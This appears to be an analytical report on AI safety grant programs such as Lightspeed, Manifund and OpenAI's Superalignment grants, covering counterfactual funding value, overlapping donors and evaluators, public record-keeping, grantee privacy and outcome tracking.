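When Hoogland's team applied to Manifund, it had secured no other funding for the project but had sent similar, broader requests to Lightspeed and SFF. Manifund's regrantors paid first, in August 2023, and the team announced Timaeus in October. The team received about $455,000 more later that fall. Manifund attributes that money to SFF, though the amount matches the sum of SFF's $426,000 and Lightspeed's $29,400.

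Hoogland told Richardson that Manifund's grant was Timaeus's first research funding and let the team start months earlier. He was also "pretty sure" that having public supporters played a significant role in winning later grants. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway.

The claim about starting sooner is more reliable than the claim about SFF. Hoogland knows what his team would have done without the money, although he was telling his funder how its grant had helped. He is less likely to know what persuaded SFF. Manifund (2025) also says that public comments by Hubinger and Kidd likely helped Timaeus raise more from SFF, but only SFF's evaluators could confirm this.

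One grant suggests that SFF's network already knew the team. SFF's table lists an early grant of $20,000 to "SLT Summit organizers", probably Hoogland's team, which had run a summit on singular learning theory and alignment in 2023. The table doesn't date the grant, so it may have come after Manifund's. If it came earlier, someone with an SFF budget had backed the team without any prompting from Manifund.

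The value of Manifund's grant depends heavily on the chance that the team would have found money elsewhere. Suppose there was an 80% chance that SFF would have funded it three months later, and a 20% chance that the team would have given up. Timaeus operated for about 34 months between August 2023 and the launch of Resolution. The grant's expected effect, in months of work by the team, would then be

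0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 34 = 9.2 months.

Nearly three-quarters of this expected effect comes from the possibility that Timaeus would never have existed. If the chance of later funding were 95%, the expected effect would fall to about 4.6 months. These probabilities are invented, and a team that SFF turned down might have found another donor within a year. But they illustrate how someone can consistently believe both that the team would probably have been funded anyway and that the grant was very valuable.

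Manifund argues that even three months can matter a great deal. It cites a forecast, AI 2040, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates AI research. Starting a safety project three months earlier might then make its results available in time. This helps only if the project keeps its head start, and a team that starts in August rather than November may lose it if it has to wait for a new employee, another grant or a larger model to study.

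Timaeus later depended much less on Manifund. When its 2024 request on the site raised far less than it sought, the UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and SFF supplied the rest of the money it needed to keep operating, according to Timaeus's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026). That money didn't necessarily pay for the work Timaeus had proposed on Manifund.

### Why more funders might have helped

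The new programs opened when other money was especially scarce. The Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate fell from 37.4% to 19.3% between its two reports. Zhang and colleagues say the fund's bar for funding was highest around September 2023, just after Lightspeed's first decisions. Researchers whom Lightspeed or Manifund supported that summer were therefore less likely to find the money elsewhere than they would have been a year earlier.

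Different evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same applicant, even with the same donor's money. None of Lightspeed's evaluators took part in SFF's previous or next round. Lightspeed recommended $29,400 for Timaeus, and SFF's evaluators then added $426,000. With only Lightspeed's evaluators, Timaeus might have received about 6% of that total. They may have left the larger grant to SFF on purpose, but an applicant evaluated by two groups is still less exposed to one group's mistake.

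Habryka described Lightspeed partly as a way to create competition between methods of distributing money from Tallinn and other donors. This competition could help applicants even without new donors, since a funder has more reason to answer quickly if it wants credit for finding good projects or knows that others are considering the same one.

Manifund's public proposals sometimes brought in money from outside the program. Open Philanthropy contributed to Gavin Leech's survey after a staff member learned of it from a forum post by Manifund. Kidd said someone had contacted him about funding MATS after seeing its proposal on the site. In these cases a regrantor's grant, or just a public page, may have increased a project's total funding rather than replacing other money.

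### Shared donors and shared judges

Tallinn funded much of this apparent variety. He was the largest funder of both Lightspeed and SFF, and SFF paid for most of Manifund's smaller budgets. He also supported the Long-Term Future Fund, an obvious alternative for a rejected applicant. That fund was due $564,000 of his money from SFF, in addition to its grant from Lightspeed.

Tallinn might have given away much of the same money without Lightspeed. SFF had expected its round to distribute between $9M and $21M, but it recommended only $9.16M in grants. Lightspeed's grants and the early grants brought the total to $21.29M, just above the top of that range. These figures fit the explanation that Lightspeed distributed money SFF would otherwise have granted. But SFF's figure could also be low because its evaluators liked fewer applicants than usual, and the total could be high because Tallinn decided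 to give more.

The programs also shared people. Habryka was still a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund while he ran Lightspeed. Aschenbrenner had one of Manifund's large budgets and later helped launch OpenAI's grants. Three Manifund regrantors, Gleave (FAR AI), Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) and Kidd (MATS), led organizations that Lightspeed funded. In a later comment on Manifund, Kidd disclosed that he advised Catalyze Impact, which appears to have received $30,000 from Lightspeed.

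Manifund lent $300,000 to Lightcone, which ran Lightspeed, when Lightcone was short of cash. Manifund also asked Lightspeed for money for its regranting program but didn't get it.

When a new program needs experienced people, it can end up relying on the same small network. *Find funding fast* describes a directory of AI safety projects for donors, intended to be more public than the existing funds and to help small projects that get little attention. The directory's first reviewers included the Manifund regrantors Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch. They had relevant experience, but an applicant they had already turned down on Manifund wouldn't gain much from the directory.

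Regranting was also less different from committee decisions than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues say the Long-Term Future Fund leans toward making a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral. In one case, a manager strongly supported giving $99,330 to a group that maintains AI safety websites. Two others examined the proposal in detail and doubted that it met the fund's bar, but it passed a vote. A good researcher with one enthusiastic supporter might have had a fair chance at the older fund too, if the fund had the money.

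The shared money and contacts weaken the claim that these programs found people nobody else would have supported. They count less strongly against the claim about speed, because a researcher who has to pay rent is better off getting the same donor's money in August than in December.

### How to find out what the grants changed

The best evidence would come from comparing grantees with applicants who narrowly missed out. Those applicants resemble grantees more closely than the average rejected applicant does, so differences in what the two groups did next are more likely to be due to the money.

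Lightspeed could identify applicants who narrowly missed funding in an unusual way, by rerunning its algorithm as if it had another $2M and listing who would have received grants. A researcher could then ask these applicants and the lowest-ranked grantees whether they did the proposed project, when they started and who paid. Lightspeed changed much more if most of the rejected applicants gave up than if most found other money within a few months, in which case it mainly saved its grantees time.

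Such a study would detect only large effects. Suppose it followed 30 people in each group, and 70% of the funded group and 40% of the rejected group carried out their projects. The 95% confidence interval for that 30-point difference would run from about 6 to 54 points. The study would be even less useful for measuring the value of the research, because one exceptional project could outweigh all the others.

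The Long-Term Future Fund could run a similar comparison with the grants that met its bar in 2023 but were put on hold. If it later made some of them and not others, it could check how many projects survived the delay and how many went ahead without its money. The fund has published examples of grants it narrowly rejected to show donors what more money would buy, but it presented them as hypothetical, so nobody can check what happened to them.

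In December 2023, Manifund refused two grants only because it lacked the money, which makes them close to an experiment on whether funding changed what happened. Two cases are too few to show how often refused applicants find other funding, but these applicants could say whether someone else paid and how long it took.

For future rounds, the easiest improvement would be to ask applicants what they will do if rejected, and to follow up a year later. Timaeus's proposal listed its pending requests to Lightspeed and SFF, which is largely why outsiders can judge its case. Funders could also record the date of each application, decision and payment. Those dates would show how much sooner a grantee was paid than the next funder would have paid them, without relying on anyone's memory.

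## What the public records show and what they leave out

Of the three programs, only Manifund has a public record that lets an outsider follow a grant from proposal to payment, and sometimes to the result. Lightspeed published what it gave but almost nothing about what the money was for. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published even a list of recipients.

| | Lightspeed | Manifund | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
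| **Recipient** | A label for each of 95 grants, often just a surname | A public project page | No list; six recipients known from other sources |
| **Amount** | Yes | Yes | One known, from a university |
| **Purpose** | "General support" or still to be announced | Full proposal | Only in recipients' own papers and announcements |
| **Reason for funding** | None | Usually a public comment by the regrantor | None |
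| **Rejected proposals** | Approximate number of requests | Public proposals, but rarely a reason for passing them over | Number of proposals, from a university |
| **Progress reports** | None | Some | Quarterly emails, unpublished |
| **Final output** | No collection | Closing reports for some projects | No collection |
| **Later assessment** | None | Reviews by Manifund's own staff | None |

The upper rows are fuller partly because a program has to know who it is paying and how much. Filling in the lower rows depends on someone asking for information after the money has been paid out.

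### The missing Lightspeed announcement

For 68 of the 95 Lightspeed grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave the purpose as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". No such announcement seems to have followed. The 68 grants total $4.68M, or 49% of Lightspeed's money, and include all 50 that seem to name a person. The other 27 are for general support. To learn what a Lightspeed grantee planned to do, a reader has to guess from the label or find the grantee's own account.

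Lightspeed Grants disclosed less than it had prepared applicants to expect. In its launch post, it warned them that its staff, evaluators or funders might publish their evaluations, and it gave them a separate field for confidential information. Habryka also complained in the post that donors to the Long-Term Future Fund had little insight into its grants, especially since it had started writing fewer reports. Lightspeed let its own funders read the applications and the evaluators' reasoning, but everyone else learned less about its grants than about the Long-Term Future Fund's.

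The announcement may be missing because Lightcone lacked staff time, since it had trouble paying for the work already done on the round. Habryka has also said that giving away millions of dollars did not combine well with being sued by FTX, though he was explaining why there was no second round.

Some of the missing information could still come out. SFF lets its evaluators publish the values they entered in the S-Process if they protect applicants' privacy and don't name colleagues who want to stay anonymous. If Lightspeed kept its evaluators' entries and follows the same rule, any evaluator could publish their own now. Comparing those values with what grantees later did would help show which evaluators had judged well.

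SFF also records disagreement by putting an asterisk beside a grant for each evaluator who wants to disown it publicly. This round had no asterisks, but that is weak evidence that the evaluators agreed, because many would hesitate to embarrass a grantee in public.

### Manifund's record after payment

Manifund aimed to handle most applications and screening in public, and believes it has built the largest public database of grant applications in effective altruism. Some applicants liked this. Brian Wang, who wanted to develop antiviral drugs, said discussing his request with a regrantor in real time was "a breath of fresh air". Lantern Bioworks got free publicity when its proposal reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum.

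Someone judging a grant years later benefits mainly because the regrantor gave reasons before anyone knew the result. A reader of Aschenbrenner's case for Perez's projects, for example, knows to check what became of the junior researchers as well as count the papers.

The results of the grants are harder to find. Manifund's index of regrantors' grants lists the date, regrantor, project and amount, with extracts from the regrantors' reasons for the largest projects, but it doesn't include results. Readers have to open each project's page, which has a heading for results and major changes from the original proposal. It makes sense to ask about changes because some grantees, like Bloom, do their most useful work after dropping the original plan.

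Manifund doesn't appear to have published how many of its 54 grants from 2023 ended with a closing report. The reports vary widely. Timaeus accounted for each of the four projects in its 2024 request, whereas Farnik reported only that the money had gone toward salary. Other grantees, including Perez and Bloom, posted useful updates during their projects.

One person could check all 54 pages and count the reports in four and a half hours, at five minutes a page. The count would be more useful if it recorded whether each report describes what the grantee finished, since otherwise Farnik's single sentence would count as much as Timaeus's full account.

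Manifund's record of rejections is also incomplete. People post proposals before anyone has funded them, so many unsuccessful ones are public. But regrantors don't have to explain why they pass over a proposal, and in its review of 2023, Manifund doesn't name the two grants it refused in December for lack of money.

### OpenAI's quarterly emails

OpenAI asked its grantees for a brief email every quarter and for public results at the end of the grant. If all 50 or so grants lasted a year, OpenAI should have received about 200 emails. It doesn't appear to have published any of them or collected the results in one place. For a grantee who started in April 2024, the first email would have been due around the end of June, after OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team.

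Grantees had to make their results public, which should have led to papers, but OpenAI doesn't ask them in its published terms to name the grant in their work. A grantee could therefore follow the rule without disclosing who funded the research. This may be one reason outsiders can identify so few of the recipients.

OpenAI has been more open about a later program. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects on how society can adapt to AI. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) named several of the recipients, including the American Enterprise Institute and the Tax Foundation, using details that Semafor received before the announcement. Although a graduate student might not welcome such publicity as think tanks usually do, OpenAI could have named the professors and laboratories among its Superalignment grantees and let individuals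 choose whether to be named.

### Award lists from other funders

OpenAI also helps pay for the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with more than $10M from AI companies and philanthropists, including Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that now manages the fund, is more open about its recipients. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, and gives the title of each project, so anyone can look for the results in a few years. Morgan State University, for example, is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

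The announcement gives only a total of more than $5M, or at least $450,000 per project on average. If one of the projects produces a single short paper, nobody outside the fund will know whether it cost $50,000 or $1M. Lightspeed's record gives exact amounts but hardly any purposes. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs its own grants program, gives both in a single line when it lists $10,000 to Kasey Markel for genetically engineered corn.

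The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more about how it chose projects for the Alignment Project. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about 7% of all applicants and 59% of those shortlisted. The 41 shortlisted applicants it did not fund would be a good group to compare with the grantees later. AISI also published a full list of awards and its criteria for the shortlist, such as feasibility and the strength of the team.

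It described three of the projects in more detail, and some of these descriptions will be easier to check than others. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a way of training neural networks that should make it easier to predict which solution a network will settle on. They plan to test it at a meaningful scale and find out whether a change to the network's attention blocks speeds up training, and a reader could tell whether they had done so. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris want to build a more systematic framework for balancing safety and capability. Their project might turn out to be more important, but it will be harder to tell whether they have succeeded.

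Publishing a list also protects the information when a program changes hands, since private files can easily go missing. The Meridian Institute, which first ran the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund.

### Why grantees ask for privacy

EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, made public reports optional after several people said they weren't applying because the funder would write about them. A fund manager sympathized with applicants who worried about future jobs or wanted money for mental health support. Refusing a report very rarely affects an individual's chances of getting a grant, although it may slightly reduce an established organization's.

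Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, or 16%, asked that their grants not be reported publicly. Bergal and colleagues put these grants at $1.41M in total, or about $27,000 each, compared with an average of about $37,000 across all grants paid in that period. The fund's list for the same months also includes about 70 anonymous grants, with their amounts and purposes. One was $9,750 for three months of technical AI safety research.

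The anonymous grants total about $2.1M, more than the $1.41M that went to the 52 grantees without reports, so the two groups can't be identical. If the groups don't overlap, more than a third of the fund's grantees kept their names private. Zhang and colleagues report that in the following 11 months, 25 grantees asked for anonymity and another 13 asked for no report. These 38 grantees received $1.32M, about a fifth of the money the fund recommended.

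Some donors were unhappy with the policy, especially after FTX collapsed. One commented on the announcement that the fund could be giving money to charities run by its managers' friends without donors ever knowing. Managers replied that the charity's trustees oversee large grants, that most grants are public, and that people who don't trust the managers' judgment should probably give elsewhere. Trustees can check for fraud and conflicts of interest, but they may not be able to tell whether the research was any good.

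Another suggestion was to let donors restrict their money to grants with public reports. This would make little difference, because a fund that spends 10% of its money on private grants could cover them with unrestricted donations unless more than 90% of the money it received was restricted. A more promising idea was to publish totals for each type of private grant, such as $100,000 in a quarter for mental health support, which would show donors how their money was used without naming the recipients.

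A funder can also explain its reasoning without naming anyone. Zhang and colleagues did this when describing a $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology, which could be dangerous to discuss in detail. The recipient had other funding for most of the year and asked the fund for the rest. Two outside experts supported the project, and Zhang thought it might be one of the fund's three best biosecurity grants that year, despite some risk of harm.

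Even so, Zhang had become slightly less willing to make anonymous grants. Some grantees probably request anonymity just because disclosing their funder is a nuisance, which is understandable but leaves everyone else knowing less. Another manager disagreed. Grant size seems a reasonable way to decide most cases. A student who receives $3,000 for a course has more to lose from publicity than donors have to gain, but anonymity is harder to justify for a $250,000 grant, the amount one anonymous recipient got for a conference.

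Funders can also be too polite in public reports. The Long-Term Future Fund has let grantees read its reports before publication, which helps catch mistakes but probably discourages harsh comments. The fund has still criticized some grantees. Zhang and colleagues noted that Robert Miles had released few videos recently and thought his other projects were less valuable than his YouTube channel. Habryka counted Alexander Turner's grants among the fund's best in recent years but doubted the directions of his research.

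Both men were getting money, which presumably made the criticism easier to accept. A rejected applicant would face the same embarrassment and get no grant, which is a good reason to keep those assessments private. The funder should still keep them on file, because otherwise it can't learn from its rejections.

### Asking again after one year and three

Astral Codex Ten follows up on its grants by emailing grantees a form and publishing their answers in their own words, with comments from the blog's author, Scott Alexander. Its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers grants from late 2021 after three years and grants from early 2024 after one.

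Alexander marked six of the first 24 grants on the list as having no new reply. For some of these, he used information from a website or an earlier update instead. Several grantees said his request had gone to their spam folder, so a missing reply didn't always mean that a project had gone badly.

The replies also contained information that a search for papers would have missed. One researcher found his project harder than expected and returned the money. A team working on software for drug trials switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. A biosecurity group said its project had gone well but asked to keep the details private. Alexander had missed that one of his grantees had been running for years and had tried to replicate 11 psychology papers.

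Knowing what happened doesn't always settle whether a grant was a success. One grant supported a campaign for a new voting system in Seattle. The city council added a rival proposal to the ballot, and the rival proposal unexpectedly won. Alexander couldn't decide whether to call this a success. Another grant paid for a survey about medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It led to a published paper, but he found it hard to tell whether the paper had any effect.

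The Long-Term Future Fund has added short notes on outcomes to some of its reports. It gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn their research on steering AI models into conference papers. Zhang and colleagues reported that two papers were online but that, as far as they knew, no conference or journal had accepted either. Because the fund had recorded the grant's aim, readers can see that the grantees had not yet achieved it.

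### What a funder should record

If a funder wants other people to be able to judge its grants later, it needs about a page of notes on each one, written in four stages. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant to Joseph Bloom is a useful example because the fund published more of its reasoning than usual. It gave him $50,000 in February 2023, before his grants from Manifund and Lightspeed.

| When | What to record | Bloom's grant |
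|---|---|---|
| **At the decision** | Recipient, amount and date; planned work; reasons for and against; what the applicant will do if rejected; what would count as success, and how likely it is | $50,000 for six months of interpretability research on trajectory models. The evaluator liked his early results and thought the subject neglected. If rejected, he would look for other funding and then for a job at a safety organization. No published definition of success. |
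| **At payment** | Date and amount paid; start date; changes to the plan; other funding; a second way to contact the grantee | Not public. |
| **After 12 months** | Links to all work, finished or not; what changed and why; who else paid; "no reply" if the grantee doesn't answer | Two posts on what models represent internally. Had switched to sparse autoencoders and released a set for GPT-2 Small. Further money from Manifund and Lightspeed. |
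| **After 36 months** | Who uses the work; what the grantee does now; what the grantee and an independent reader think would have happened without the grant | SAE Lens in common use. Had contributed to Gemma Scope and gone on to lead work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. No published independent judgment. |

A six-month grant from February 2023 would have run out around August, so Manifund, Lightspeed and MATS probably deserve more credit for the later work on sparse autoencoders. The entry for payment is blank, and it is hard to be more precise without knowing when each program paid him.

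The evaluator's note about Bloom's alternatives is the most useful part of the record. The evaluator thought working at an organization was generally more productive than independent research and encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs, but thought he might well not get one. Later readers can compare this with what happened. The note also suggests that the grant might have done harm if it had kept him from taking a good job, a possibility readers would be unlikely to consider if they saw only a list of his publications.

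A funder can test its own judgment by recording its estimate of each grant's chance of success. If it estimates that each of 20 grants has a 30% chance of producing a paper that other researchers use, about six should do so. If only one does, the funder was probably too optimistic, even if that one paper justifies the whole program.

Funders should also settle privacy questions when they decide on a grant, because applicants are easy to reach then. A grantee could choose to be named immediately, later or never, while the funder always publishes the amount and a general purpose. Astral Codex Ten does something similar for a few secret projects, which it plans to mention once they become public.

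Following up on the grants need not take much staff time. If checking each of Lightspeed's 95 grants took one hour after 12 months and two more hours after 36 months, the total would be 285 hours, less than a quarter of the eight months of staff time Lightcone spent running the round.
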